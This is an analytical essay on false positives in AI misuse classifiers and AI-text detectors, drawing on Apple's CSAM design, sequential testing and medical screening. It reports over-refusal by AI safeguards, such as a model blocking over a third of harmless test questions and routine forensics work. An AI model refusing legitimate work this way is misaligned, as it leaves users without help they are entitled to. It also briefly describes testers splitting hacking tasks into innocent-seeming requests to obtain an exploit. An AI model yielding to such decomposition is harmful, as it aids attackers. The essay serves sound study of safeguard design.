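These calculations fail if errors cluster on particular people. A detector that mistakes a student's style for AI writing will probably do so again on the next essay. A security tester who asks about break-ins will keep asking about them, and may be wrongly flagged each time.

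Suppose an AI company has 100,000 innocent developers who each send 1,000 requests. In one case, the classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.05% for every developer. In the other, the rate is 3% for 1,000 security testers and 0.02% for the remaining 99,000 developers, which also averages almost exactly 0.05%.

| False flags | Developers affected, same rate for all | Developers affected, errors concentrated on testers |
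|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 39,400 | 18,900 |
| 3 or more | 1,440 | 1,110 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 1,000 |

When false flags cluster on the same people, half as many people ever get one, but almost 60 times as many get five. Nearly all of the 1,000 people who get five are testers. A five-flag rule would catch every tester. A reviewer who assumed independent errors would expect the rule to catch only one innocent developer in 6,000, and so would take a tester's repeated flags as overwhelming evidence of guilt.

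Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, is a real example of clustering. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic. When the classifier flagged a query, the system passed it to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would produce many false positives among legitimate biology users, but accepted them so that people in other fields could use the model sooner.

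An anonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%. It blocked all the high-school biology questions and 73% of those on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test was small and captured the classifier at a single moment, but the block rate varied so much by subject that the 36% average reflects the risk for neither a biology teacher nor a philosopher. A biology teacher asking questions like these would be blocked on the first one, so the risk would not build up over many questions.

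Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CSO that the system had also rerouted his routine incident response and forensics tasks. The safeguards distorted tests of the model's ability too. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the safeguards interfered.

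Software can add to the clustering. If an AI agent automatically retries a blocked request ten times, the account may collect ten flags for one mistake. The company can avoid this by counting one flag per task. A company's response to an early flag can also affect later ones. OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A biologist wrongly placed in that group would then get more refusals. If the company counted those refusals as new evidence, it would be treating the results of its first mistake as confirmation.

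### Errors per essay and per applicant

In their admissions study, Isley and colleagues report false-positive rates both per essay and per applicant, which makes it possible to check how strongly errors cluster among writers. Each applicant submitted five essays and counts as flagged if the detector flags at least one. The table compares the actual rates per applicant with those the formula predicts for independent errors. It uses the 2022 cycle, whose deadline fell one day after the release of ChatGPT.

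| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants flagged, predicted | Applicants flagged, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: AI, high confidence | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero: AI or mixed, any confidence | 1.6% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Pangram: AI | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Pangram: AI or mixed | 2.8% | 13.2% | 11.9% |

Most errors hit different people. The rates per applicant are four to five times the rates per essay and only slightly below the predictions, whereas the two rates would be equal if the detectors had always flagged the same few writers. Under Pangram's loosest definition, each wrongly flagged applicant had about 1.2 flagged essays on average, compared with the 1.06 expected if errors were independent. This suggests mild clustering, although the difference is small enough to be partly chance.

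Admissions offices could reduce false accusations by requiring at least two flagged essays before they act on an applicant. If errors under GPTZero's strictest definition were independent, only about one honest applicant in 11,000 would have two flagged essays. Flagged applicants in the 2023 and 2024 cycles had an average of 2.32 flagged essays, so a two-essay rule would still catch many AI users. It would miss anyone who used AI for only one essay.

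The results are less reassuring about rare individuals whose style the detector nearly always flags. If one applicant in 1,000 wrote this way, the averages in the table would barely change, but that person would fail any multiple-flag rule. The essays also covered different subjects, whereas a student who writes 40 laboratory reports uses much the same form each time. If the strictest GPTZero false-flag rates of 0.1% to 0.3% per essay did apply independently to each of 40 pieces of coursework, between 4% and 11% of honest students would be flagged at least once.

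### Apple's threshold of 30 matches

One well-documented multiple-flag rule comes from a system that Apple announced in August 2021 to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos people uploaded to iCloud. Software on the phone would reduce each photo to a digital fingerprint that stays the same after resizing or cropping, and compare it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple would not be able to read the results, or even count the matches, until the number of matches for an account passed a threshold. Staff would then examine low-resolution copies of the matching photos before Apple disabled or reported the account.

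Apple (2021) reported that its system produced three false matches when tested on 100 million photos that were not abuse images. To be cautious, Apple assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, and assumed that every photo library was larger than the largest one on its servers. It then set the threshold at 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

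Apple did not give the library size it used, but it can be estimated. If errors are independent and occur once in a million photos, the chance of 30 false matches reaches one in a trillion at a library of about 5.8 million photos. For someone with 10,000 photos, a threshold of five matches would have met the same target. Apple described its margin on the error rate as "two orders of magnitude", but one in a million is only 33 times the measured rate. This difference matters little because the assumed library size adds a much larger margin.

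The larger weakness is the assumption of independence. Open Privacy, a privacy research group, objected that outsiders knew nothing about the photos Apple had tested, and that the matching software might perform differently on different kinds of images. Apple had also tested about 500,000 images of legal adult pornography and found no false matches. That result is compatible with a false-match rate of up to about six in a million, so the test could not confirm the assumed rate for the kind of image most likely to cause trouble.

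If the errors were independent, even a rate several times higher would not have mattered much. But suppose, as an extreme case, that false matches came in groups of 30 similar photos. A library of 10,000 photos would contain 333 such groups. If each group had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the risk of wrongly flagging the account would be about one in 3,000. An attacker could also create such a group deliberately by sending someone harmless pictures altered to match the database. The blog Educated Guesswork describes Apple's plan to check for this with a second, independent fingerprint before staff saw any pictures.

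Much of the criticism had little to do with error rates. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reports that security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared that governments could use the system for mass surveillance. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that customers and Apple employees also objected. Apple's main answer was to accept a fingerprint only if child-safety organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions had supplied it, so that no single government could add images.

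Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later told the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, that scanning people's private photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to wider surveillance, objections that no choice of threshold could have removed.

AI companies could still copy Apple's promise to publish the threshold and let users check it on their own devices, but this would be riskier for them. Someone who knew Apple's threshold would still have had trouble evading a match with a known image, whereas someone misusing an AI model could stop just below a published limit.

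### Wald's sequential test

A fixed count ignores how far apart the flags are and how many requests were not flagged. A sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies, uses this information. It updates a likelihood ratio after every observation and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction.

The operator first chooses two error rates: α, the chance of acting against an innocent account, and β, the chance of clearing a misuser. These give two bounds:

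act if the likelihood ratio is at least (1 − β) ÷ α

clear the account if the likelihood ratio is at most β ÷ (1 − α)

The operator keeps watching while the ratio is between the bounds. The bounds are slightly approximate because the ratio usually jumps past them instead of landing on them.

Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of requests from innocent accounts and 2% of requests from misusers, who also send mostly harmless requests. The company accepts an α of 0.1% and a β of 10%, so the bounds are 900 and 0.1. The ratio starts at 1. Each flag multiplies it by 2% ÷ 0.05%, or 40, and each request without a flag multiplies it by 98% ÷ 99.95%, or about 0.98. One account's ratio might then change as follows.

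| Event | Likelihood ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| 100 requests without a flag | 0.14 |
| First flag | 5.6 |
| 50 requests without a flag | 2.1 |
| Second flag | 83 |
| 30 requests without a flag | 46 |
| Third flag | 1,845 |

The third flag takes the ratio past 900, after 183 requests. If the account had sent 17 more harmless requests before its first flag, the ratio would have fallen to 0.1 and the company would have cleared it. Most innocent accounts are cleared this way after 117 requests, because they average only one false flag per 2,000 requests.

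If the company starts a new test each time it clears an account, an innocent developer goes through about eight tests in 1,000 requests. With a 0.1% risk of error in each test, the chance of being wrongly flagged at least once is about 0.8%, so the company has to set α for the whole period rather than for a single test.

If the company instead kept one ratio running indefinitely, a long clean record would give the user too much credit. After 1,000 requests without a flag, the ratio would be about three in a billion, and it would take eight flags in a row to bring it back above 900. A thief who took over the account could exploit that record. CUSUM, a later variant that engineers use to detect changes in a process, avoids this by never letting the ratio fall below 1.

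The upper bound does not account for the base rate. In the earlier example of one million accounts, a ratio of 900 meant only an 8% chance of misuse. At that base rate, reaching the 91% needed for banning and reporting a user would require a ratio of about 100,000, which takes at least four flags. An operator that knows its base rate and has weighed the harms should set the upper bound from the expected-cost rule, then check the resulting α.

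Wald's test can also use the exact score of every request, including those below the threshold. This matters because, as OpenAI warns, a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes outside testers who divided hacking tasks into requests that seemed defensive or educational. In four sessions they got a working exploit, though only with help from a weaker model. A count of flags would miss requests like these, but if each of ten requests were twice as common among misusers as among innocent users, their combined ratio would be 1,024.

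Multiplying the evidence from ten requests overstates it if they all look suspicious for the same reason, such as a single legitimate project, just as it does with two detectors that make the same mistakes. The flags in the worked case have the same problem. A security tester who is falsely flagged on 3% of requests looks more like a misuser, who is flagged on 2%, than like an ordinary customer, and would usually cross the upper bound after about a hundred requests.

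The company can reduce this error by comparing testers with other testers. If innocent testers trigger flags on 3% of requests and attackers posing as testers trigger them on 6%, each flag only doubles the ratio, and the account needs at least ten flags to reach 900. The test then takes longer, but the user's profession no longer counts as evidence of guilt. For this comparison, the company has to know who the testers are and measure their false-positive rate separately.

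### Published error rates of provider classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of a system that blocks attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers chose thresholds under caps on false positives. The strictest cap allowed an increase of 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of chatbot conversations. On 5,000 real Claude conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

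The later system described by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. It ran in the background on real traffic, so these flags did not affect users. A first check that used little compute examined all traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to a more accurate classifier, so the first check could make many mistakes without refusing anyone.

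The 0.38% figure is a share of conversations and the 0.05% figure is a share of queries, so the sevenfold difference between them overstates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a version of the older design on production queries. It refused 0.073% of them, so the new system refused about a third less. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but attackers found serious weaknesses in them more often, and they cost more to run.

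These rates count all refusals, including correct ones. Since nearly all users are innocent, the false-positive rate per query is at most about 0.05%, and lower if some of the refusals were correct.

More recent figures are harder to compare.

| System | Published figure | Unit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First constitutional classifiers, 2025 | 0.38 points more refusals | Conversation | Classifier, all refusals |
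| Later constitutional classifiers, December 2025 | 0.05% | Query | Classifier, all refusals |
| Claude Fable 5 biology update, August 2026 | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Change in biology-related fallbacks | Classifier, all fallbacks |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 0.34% | Harmless test prompt | The model's own refusals on claude.ai |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2.2% | Harmless biology test prompt | The model's own refusals |

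Anthropic reports the effect of the biology update only as a relative change, so readers can't tell how many harmless queries the classifier still blocks. If it had blocked 40% of a biologist's queries before, an 85% cut would leave 6%, and someone who asked 100 questions would still almost certainly trigger it at least once. Anthropic acknowledges that the model is still unsuitable for professional biology research because it blocks work such as virology and toxicology.

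Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier produces fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but is still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. The company charts block rates on samples of defensive work. It used a language model to identify purely defensive sessions, so the measured error rate depends partly on how accurately that model classified them.

The last two rows of the table measure the language model's own refusals, before any separate classifier acts, on test prompts chosen for sensitive subjects. They are therefore poor estimates of how often an ordinary customer gets a refusal. Newer models do not always make fewer errors. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 1.1% of the harmless biology prompts. GPT-6 Astra refuses twice as many but handles dangerous biology prompts more safely.

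The figures in the table cover refusals and fallbacks, not wrongful warnings, suspensions or bans, and none of them is a rate per account. A rate per account can't be calculated from a rate per query alone, even an exact one, because it also depends on how the false flags are distributed. If a million innocent accounts each send 1,000 queries, a false-positive rate of 0.05% produces 500,000 false flags. These would affect about 393,000 accounts, most of them only once, if they were spread at random, but could hit 5,000 accounts 100 times each if they were concentrated on researchers in a few fields.

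A company could show how errors build up over repeated checks by publishing how many innocent accounts get one, three or five flags in a month, with separate figures for fields such as biology and security. It would have to estimate how many flagged accounts are innocent by reviewing a random sample of them, but it could publish the results without disclosing its thresholds.

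## Lessons from medical screening: matching the action to the evidence

Errors build up in medical screening too. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 2.5% of European women who have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, get a false-positive result. Over ten screenings, about one woman in five gets at least one. A false positive on a mammogram leads to further tests, whereas a flag for AI misuse can lead straight to a penalty, as it did for Orion Newby. Doctors have had decades to work out what should happen between a positive test and drastic action.

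### Screening and diagnosis

Screening searches a large, apparently healthy population for people at higher risk of a disease, as *Evidence and recommendations NHS population screening* explains. Those people can then have diagnostic tests. Many turn out to be healthy. In the Netherlands, 71% of the women referred after a mammogram in 2019 did not have cancer, according to *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*. Operating on everyone referred would mean operating mostly on women without cancer, so doctors first do further imaging and sometimes a biopsy. Mao and colleagues found that in Stockholm, half of the recalled women who attended had their follow-up within 13 days of the mammogram, and 90% had it within 27 days.

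Most people who take a screening test feel well and will never develop the disease. The UK National Screening Committee's *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening* (2026) therefore calls for stronger evidence to introduce screening than many other kinds of health care need.

A text detector run on every essay is a screening test, and so is a provider's classifier run on every request. A reviewer who receives a complaint about one account is more like a doctor whose patient has found a lump, because the complaint is already a reason for suspicion.

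### Wilson and Jungner's principles

In 1968 the World Health Organization published ten principles of screening by Max Wilson and Gunnar Jungner. The disease should be an important health problem, doctors should understand how it develops, and it should have a recognisable early stage. A screening programme should have a suitable test that the population finds acceptable, an agreed policy on whom to treat, an accepted treatment, and facilities for diagnosis and treatment. Its cost should be in proportion to other medical spending, and the search for cases should continue over time.

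*Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process* (Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues, 2018) identified 41 lists of screening principles published since 1968, including the original, and condensed their 367 principles into 12. Six of the 12 concern the programme around the test, such as its staffing, ethics and balance of benefits and harms, compared with only three of the original ten. Only five of the 20 items in the UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme* are about the test itself. A school that has bought an accurate detector has therefore dealt with only a small part of what a health service would have to settle before screening anyone.

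The British criteria require the whole testing process to be acceptable, from taking the sample to delivering the result. School AI detectors often fall short of this. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023) reports that Turnitin switched on its detector in April 2023 with less than 24 hours' notice, no way to turn it off, and no detailed account of how it worked. At some universities, students never see their own scores. AI providers have a similar problem when users don't know that a classifier is checking their requests.

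A health service must also know how test values are distributed in the population it will screen, and agree on a cut-off and a policy for investigating positive results. The researchers who ran detectors on old admissions essays did this for their programme. A school that adopts the vendor's cut-off and lets each instructor decide what to do next meets neither requirement. AI companies can measure scores on their own traffic, and OpenAI has published a sequence of responses to repeated flags. But the companies set their cut-offs privately, and users can't judge whether they are reasonable.

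Breast screening depends on a good confirmatory test, in which a pathologist examines tissue from a biopsy. Schools have no test as reliable. A provider's reviewer can confirm what the user asked for, but often not why they asked for it.

The British criteria also require evidence from high-quality randomised trials that the benefits of the whole screening programme exceed its harms. A comparable trial for schools would randomly assign courses to use a detector or not, then compare how much students learned, as measured by supervised exams, and how many innocent students had to defend themselves. Measuring the detector's accuracy isn't enough, because students might learn no more even if the detector is accurate.

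Britain's screening committee will not consider a programme further if it offers no prospect of benefit to the person screened. AI detectors in schools fail this criterion outright, because a penalty for AI use mainly benefits other people. A school could come closer to meeting it if its first response were to help the student with the writing. AI providers also act mostly for the benefit of others, except when a classifier picks up signs that a user is in distress.

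### What false alarms do to healthy people

Researchers have studied the effects of false-positive mammograms far more thoroughly than those of false accusations of AI use. In *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography*, Brodersen and Siersma (2013) followed 272 Danish women for three years after false-positive mammograms and compared them with 174 women who had breast cancer and 864 who had normal results on the same day at the same clinic. The women filled in a questionnaire on 12 outcomes, including anxiety, sleep and relationships.

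Before the final diagnosis, women with false positives scored 5.9 points higher on an 18-point scale of dejection than women with normal results. Women who turned out to have cancer scored 6.3 points higher. The women with false positives improved after doctors cleared them, but three years later they still did worse on average than women with normal results on all 12 outcomes. The difference was statistically significant on only four. Some of these outcomes count any change in a woman's outlook or relationships, including improvements, so the scores don't measure suffering alone. About a quarter of the women with false positives had stopped answering by the three-year point.

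An American study, *Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammograms*, found less lasting harm. Tosteson, Fryback and colleagues interviewed 1,028 women by telephone shortly after a mammogram and again a year later. On an anxiety scale from 20 to 80, women with false positives averaged 35.2 at first, and the others averaged 32.7. A year later the two groups' anxiety did not differ significantly, and their general health scores did not differ significantly at either time. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* suggests that the studies disagree because the Danish questionnaire measured the specific effects of breast screening, while the American one measured general anxiety. Both results can be right, since a woman may worry about breast cancer for years without being more anxious overall.

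A few people also suffer much more than the averages suggest. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 women 18 months after screening. Most looked back on the false alarm as one of many minor stresses, but seven, or 5%, called it the worst thing they had ever experienced. A school that estimates the harm of an inquiry from a typical student's reaction would overlook the few students who react this badly.

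Being cleared quickly may help less than expected. *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography* (Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen, 2015) used the same Danish group and found no significant difference in lasting psychosocial effects between women cleared at the first recall visit and those who waited longer, some for more than 120 days. But delay itself harms accused students, because it may hold up a degree or a job offer.

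False alarms also lead some women to give up screening, which is one of the few measured examples of chilling. A study of American women covered 3.5 million mammograms, 345,343 of them false positives, according to Physician's Weekly (2024). *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that 77% of women returned for their next screening after a normal result. After a false positive, 67% returned if doctors had recommended a biopsy and 61% if they had recommended an early repeat check. In Stockholm the drop was much smaller, from 86.5% to 84.6%. But Tosteson and colleagues found that 26% of women with false positives said they had become more likely to attend, compared with 14% of women with normal results. People's stated intentions after a false alarm therefore seem to be a poor guide to what they do, so a school or AI company that wanted to measure chilling would have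 to record behaviour.

### Consent, overdiagnosis and the limits of the comparison

Women can decline a mammogram, and the British criteria require information that helps people make an informed choice about screening. *Overdiagnosis in Lung Cancer Screening* argues that doctors have a duty to point out the harms because patients tend to focus on the benefits. Students usually can't refuse a detector without failing the course, and an AI company's customers can go elsewhere only if another company offers an equally good model without the same screening. Schools and AI companies therefore can't rely on consent to justify the risk of a false flag. A school could still publish its detector's false-positive rate and let students choose a supervised essay instead.

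Screening can also harm people when the test is right. Yaffe and Mainprize (2022), in *Overdetection of Breast Cancer*, explain that some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment the patient didn't need. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* estimates that screening causes 1.25 overdiagnosed cancers for each death from breast cancer that it prevents. It also cites a much more favourable Danish estimate of two to three deaths prevented for each overdiagnosed cancer.

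Misuse classifiers can also overdiagnose. A detector may correctly flag an essay because AI polished two paragraphs, even though the ideas are the student's own. An AI provider's classifier may correctly flag a forbidden question from someone who would never have acted on the answer. Lowering the false-positive rate doesn't help these people, because their flags are true positives. The remedy is a policy that defines which violations are serious enough to pursue.

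The comparison with medicine has limits. A doctor and a patient want the same thing, and a positive mammogram implies nothing about the patient's character. A flagged student has to answer an accusation from the institution that will also judge it. Doctors can also monitor a woman more closely after a false positive for her own benefit. In the Stockholm study, 11.3% of women with a false positive developed breast cancer within 20 years, compared with 7.3% of the others, and the American Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *False Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* advises such women to keep attending. A flag may likewise carry some information about a student even after she is cleared, but a university that watched her more closely for the rest of her degree would be treating her as partly guilty.

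Tumours don't adapt to screening tests, so health services can publish their cut-offs and rely on a trial of a screening method for years. But students can run their essays through a detector before handing them in, and attackers can rephrase a request until it passes. AI companies therefore have a reason for secrecy that hospitals lack. Texas A&M University's *Challenges with AI Detection Tools* also warns that detectors struggle to keep pace as AI writing becomes more sophisticated.

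### Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds

The expected-cost rule gives an operator a single threshold for acting. But a doctor who is unsure can usually order another test, and Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, showed that this option creates two thresholds. The doctor does nothing below the lower one, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. The corresponding responses to a misuse flag are to ignore it, inquire further, or sanction the user.

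As before, p is the probability of misuse, W the harm of sanctioning an innocent person and M the harm that sanctioning a misuser prevents. Let C be the harm and expense of the inquiry itself, d the share of misusers it exposes, and f the share of innocent people it wrongly finds guilty. Ignoring the flag has a value of zero. The other two options have these values:

value of inquiring = p × d × M − (1 − p) × f × W − C

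value of sanctioning at once = p × M − (1 − p) × W

Inquiring is at least as good as ignoring the flag when its value is not negative. Solving for p gives the lower threshold:

inquire if p ≥ (f × W + C) ÷ (f × W + d × M)

Setting the two values equal to each other gives the upper threshold:

sanction without inquiry if p ≥ ((1 − f) × W − C) ÷ ((1 − f) × W + (1 − d) × M)

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives these formulas for medical tests, using different symbols.

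For the school that considers a wrongful finding 20 times as bad as a missed case, W is 20 and M is 1. Its inquiry is a conversation and a short oral examination, which causes 0.1 units of harm in staff time and worry. The inquiry exposes 80% of students who used AI and wrongly finds against 2% of those who did not. The lower threshold is therefore (0.4 + 0.1) ÷ (0.4 + 0.8), or 42%, and the upper threshold is 19.5 ÷ 19.8, or 98.5%. Without an inquiry, the school had a single threshold of 95%.

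The table applies this to the earlier example of 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000. Net benefit is the harm prevented minus the harm done, in units of M.

| Policy | AI users sanctioned | Honest students sanctioned | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold, sanction at once | 850 | 90 | −950 |
| Stricter threshold, sanction at once | 600 | 9 | +420 |
| Looser threshold, inquire first | 680 | about 2 | +550 |

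Flags at the looser threshold are right 90% of the time, which is too uncertain for a penalty but more than enough for an inquiry. The school catches more AI users than under the stricter policy and punishes fewer honest students, although it puts 90 honest students through an inquiry. It could lower the detector's threshold further, because at a base rate of 10% a flag needs a likelihood ratio of only 6.4 to justify an inquiry, compared with 180 for a penalty.

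This works only if the inquiry produces new evidence. Suppose the school instead runs the flagged essays through a second detector, which flags 95% of those written by AI and 40% of those written by humans. The school would sanction 36 honest students, and the net benefit would fall to about 88 units, even with nothing subtracted for the second check itself.

The school should probably not use the upper zone, where it would sanction a student without asking any questions. The formula allows this at 98.5%, but an accused student still has a right to reply. For dangerous requests, however, if a human review would delay an innocent user as much as a refusal would, the review is never worthwhile, and the company should refuse any request that meets its threshold.

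### How later stages affect earlier ones

Inquiries often have several stages, such as a chat with the instructor, a formal investigation and a hearing. In *Multistage Adjudication*, Kaplow (2013) analyses legal systems with the same structure and finds that nobody had given courts a coherent, noncircular standard for deciding which cases should advance. University rules can also be circular. For example, a rule that staff should investigate when there are "sufficient grounds for an investigation" doesn't define "sufficient".

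A later paper, *Optimal Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2017), treats moving to the next stage as a way to gain information, but one that burdens both the defendant and the government. The strength of evidence required at an early stage therefore depends on how burdensome the later stages are and how much they reveal. The table shows this for the school's inquiry, which exposes 80% of AI users in every row.

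| Cost of the inquiry | Honest students it wrongly finds against | Inquire from | Sanction without inquiry from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 42% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 61% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 75% | 96.5% |
| Above 0.74 | 2% | Never | 95% |

A school can open an investigation on fairly weak evidence if its investigations are quick and accurate, but it needs much stronger evidence if they take months. An investigation that does about three-quarters as much harm as a missed case is never worth opening. In that case, making investigations faster and less frightening would do more good than buying a better detector.

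These thresholds don't account for deterrence or chilling. Kaplow concludes that when both are included, the best rule for early stages differs in kind from the rule for final liability. In the example, an honest student with a 3% chance of an inquiry faces an expected harm of 0.015 units, while one with a 0.1% chance of an immediate penalty faces 0.02 units. But students may fear the inquiry more because it is far more likely, and the policy with less expected harm would then chill more of them.

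The order of the stages also matters because it affects the cost. Böttcher and Felder show that it doesn't change the accuracy of the result if the operator sanctions only people who fail every test and the tests err independently. Cheap, harmless tests that clear most people should therefore come first. Giving an oral examination to the writers of all 10,000 essays would cost the school 1,000 units, while examining only the 940 whose essays the detector flagged would cost 94.

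### A ladder of provider actions

AI companies can choose from more responses than schools can. They can refuse a reply, restrict a feature or subject, ask the user for verification, suspend the account, ban the user, or inform the authorities. The table extends the earlier example of a request that might help someone make a biological weapon. Each row includes only the harm that milder responses would not prevent, and all the figures are invented.

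| Response | Harm to an innocent user | Further harm prevented | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one reply | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Block the subject for the account | 50 | 2,000 | 2.4% |
| Suspend the account during a review | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |
| Ban the user and tell the police | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |

Company practice since 2025 broadly follows this order. The responses range from Anthropic's weaker answers to flagged biology questions, to OpenAI's extra checks on risky accounts, to the loss of access to a model after a warning. Neither company publishes the probability of misuse it requires for each step, so outsiders can check the order of the responses but not how far apart the thresholds are.

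Verification gathers more evidence about a user without penalising them. In trusted-access programmes for security and biology work, researchers who verify their identity and their work get help that other users don't. In the earlier example of 10,000 security researchers, a classifier flagged nine misusers and about 500 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of the flags were right. That justifies refusing the flagged requests, but not blocking those accounts from the whole subject. Suppose the company asks everyone flagged to verify, and 95% of the innocent researchers pass but only 10% of the misusers do. About 25 innocent people and eight misusers then fail. A user who fails has a 24% chance of being a misuser, which justifies blocking their access to the subject but not suspending their account.

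The 25 innocent people would probably include independent researchers, students and others without an employer to vouch for them. If the company always asks for the same documents, the same people will fail each time. About one misuser passes in this example, and that person may be an insider at a legitimate firm, so the company still has to monitor verified accounts.

Human review before a ban also has to be very accurate. In the example of one million accounts, 90 flags were right and about 1,000 were wrong. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the misusers but wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent accounts. They would then ban and report 81 misusers and ten innocent people. At the harm values in the last row of the table, this would prevent 40,500 units of harm and cause 50,000. If reviewers wrongly confirmed only 0.1%, the harm to innocent people would fall to 5,000 units, far less than the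 harm prevented.

### Reports to the authorities

Once a company has reported a user, it can't control what happens next or take the report back. The strength of the evidence behind these reports varies widely, even within one company. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between January and June 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matches with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came only from a classifier that looks for images nobody has confirmed or fingerprinted. A further 193 concerned conduct such as grooming or trafficking, and Anthropic does not explain the remaining 254.

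A match means that the user uploaded a copy of an image already identified as abuse. A classifier find is a prediction about a new image, which might be a family photo from the beach. Suppose users uploaded 100 million harmless images in those six months. A matching system with the error rate Apple measured for its own would produce about three false matches, a negligible share of the 12,614 matches. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless image in 100,000 would produce about 1,000 false finds, or about half of the 2,018 classifier finds. Anthropic publishes neither the number of uploads nor the error rates, so the real shares could be much lower. But the example shows why a person should check a classifier find before the company reports it, even if the company can safely report matches with less checking.

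Reports of planned violence are harder still, because a reviewer can read every word without knowing what the user will do. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). About 25 others were injured. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

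OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed this in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a referral to the police. They banned the account for breaking the usage policy but did not refer it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's bar for referral at the time. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found the attacker's second account only after her name became public.

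The classifier and the first stage of human review had therefore worked, and the failure was in the action that followed. A ban did little to prevent violence, since the attacker could open another account and didn't need ChatGPT to shoot people. The criteria for referring an account to the police also required evidence that a conversation may never contain. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the same account to the police. It also promised to periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems for detecting potential violence.

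A lower bar for such cases is consistent with the expected-cost rule. In the weapons example, the bar for a report was 91% because the refusal had already prevented most of the harm. Refusing to chat with someone who is planning a shooting prevents almost none of the harm, so nearly all the benefit must come from the report. If a report on a real attacker prevents 200 times as much harm as in the weapons example, or 100,000 units, the bar falls to about 5%. A company would then accept sending police to as many as 20 innocent people to reach one attacker.

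Whether OpenAI's new threshold is right depends on how many other accounts would meet it. O'Leary gives no figure, and a single disaster isn't enough to estimate one. Many people write about violence in fiction, in anger or in despair, and a police visit to someone in a mental health crisis can itself lead to harm. Under the British screening criteria, health services should expect public pressure for more sensitive tests and have a scientific justification for their decisions. OpenAI was under this kind of pressure when it promised to reassess its thresholds, two days after meeting Canadian ministers. To justify the change, it could review a sample of past bans for violent content, count how many would have been referred to the police under the new criteria, and check public records to see how many of those users went on to harm anyone.

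OpenAI also promised to direct users in distress to helplines in their own communities. This comes closest to medical screening, because the person flagged is the one who may benefit, and a user flagged by mistake loses almost nothing. OpenAI can therefore suggest a helpline on much weaker evidence than it would need to report a user.

### Switching the detector off

A health service doesn't introduce a screening programme unless it can show that the programme does more good than harm. Several universities have likewise decided not to use AI text detectors. Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's in August 2023, after several months of use. Turnitin claimed a false-positive rate of 1%, and Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers in 2022, so the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. The university also cited the lack of information about how the detector worked, evidence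 of bias against non-native speakers, and the privacy risks of sending students' work to other detection companies.

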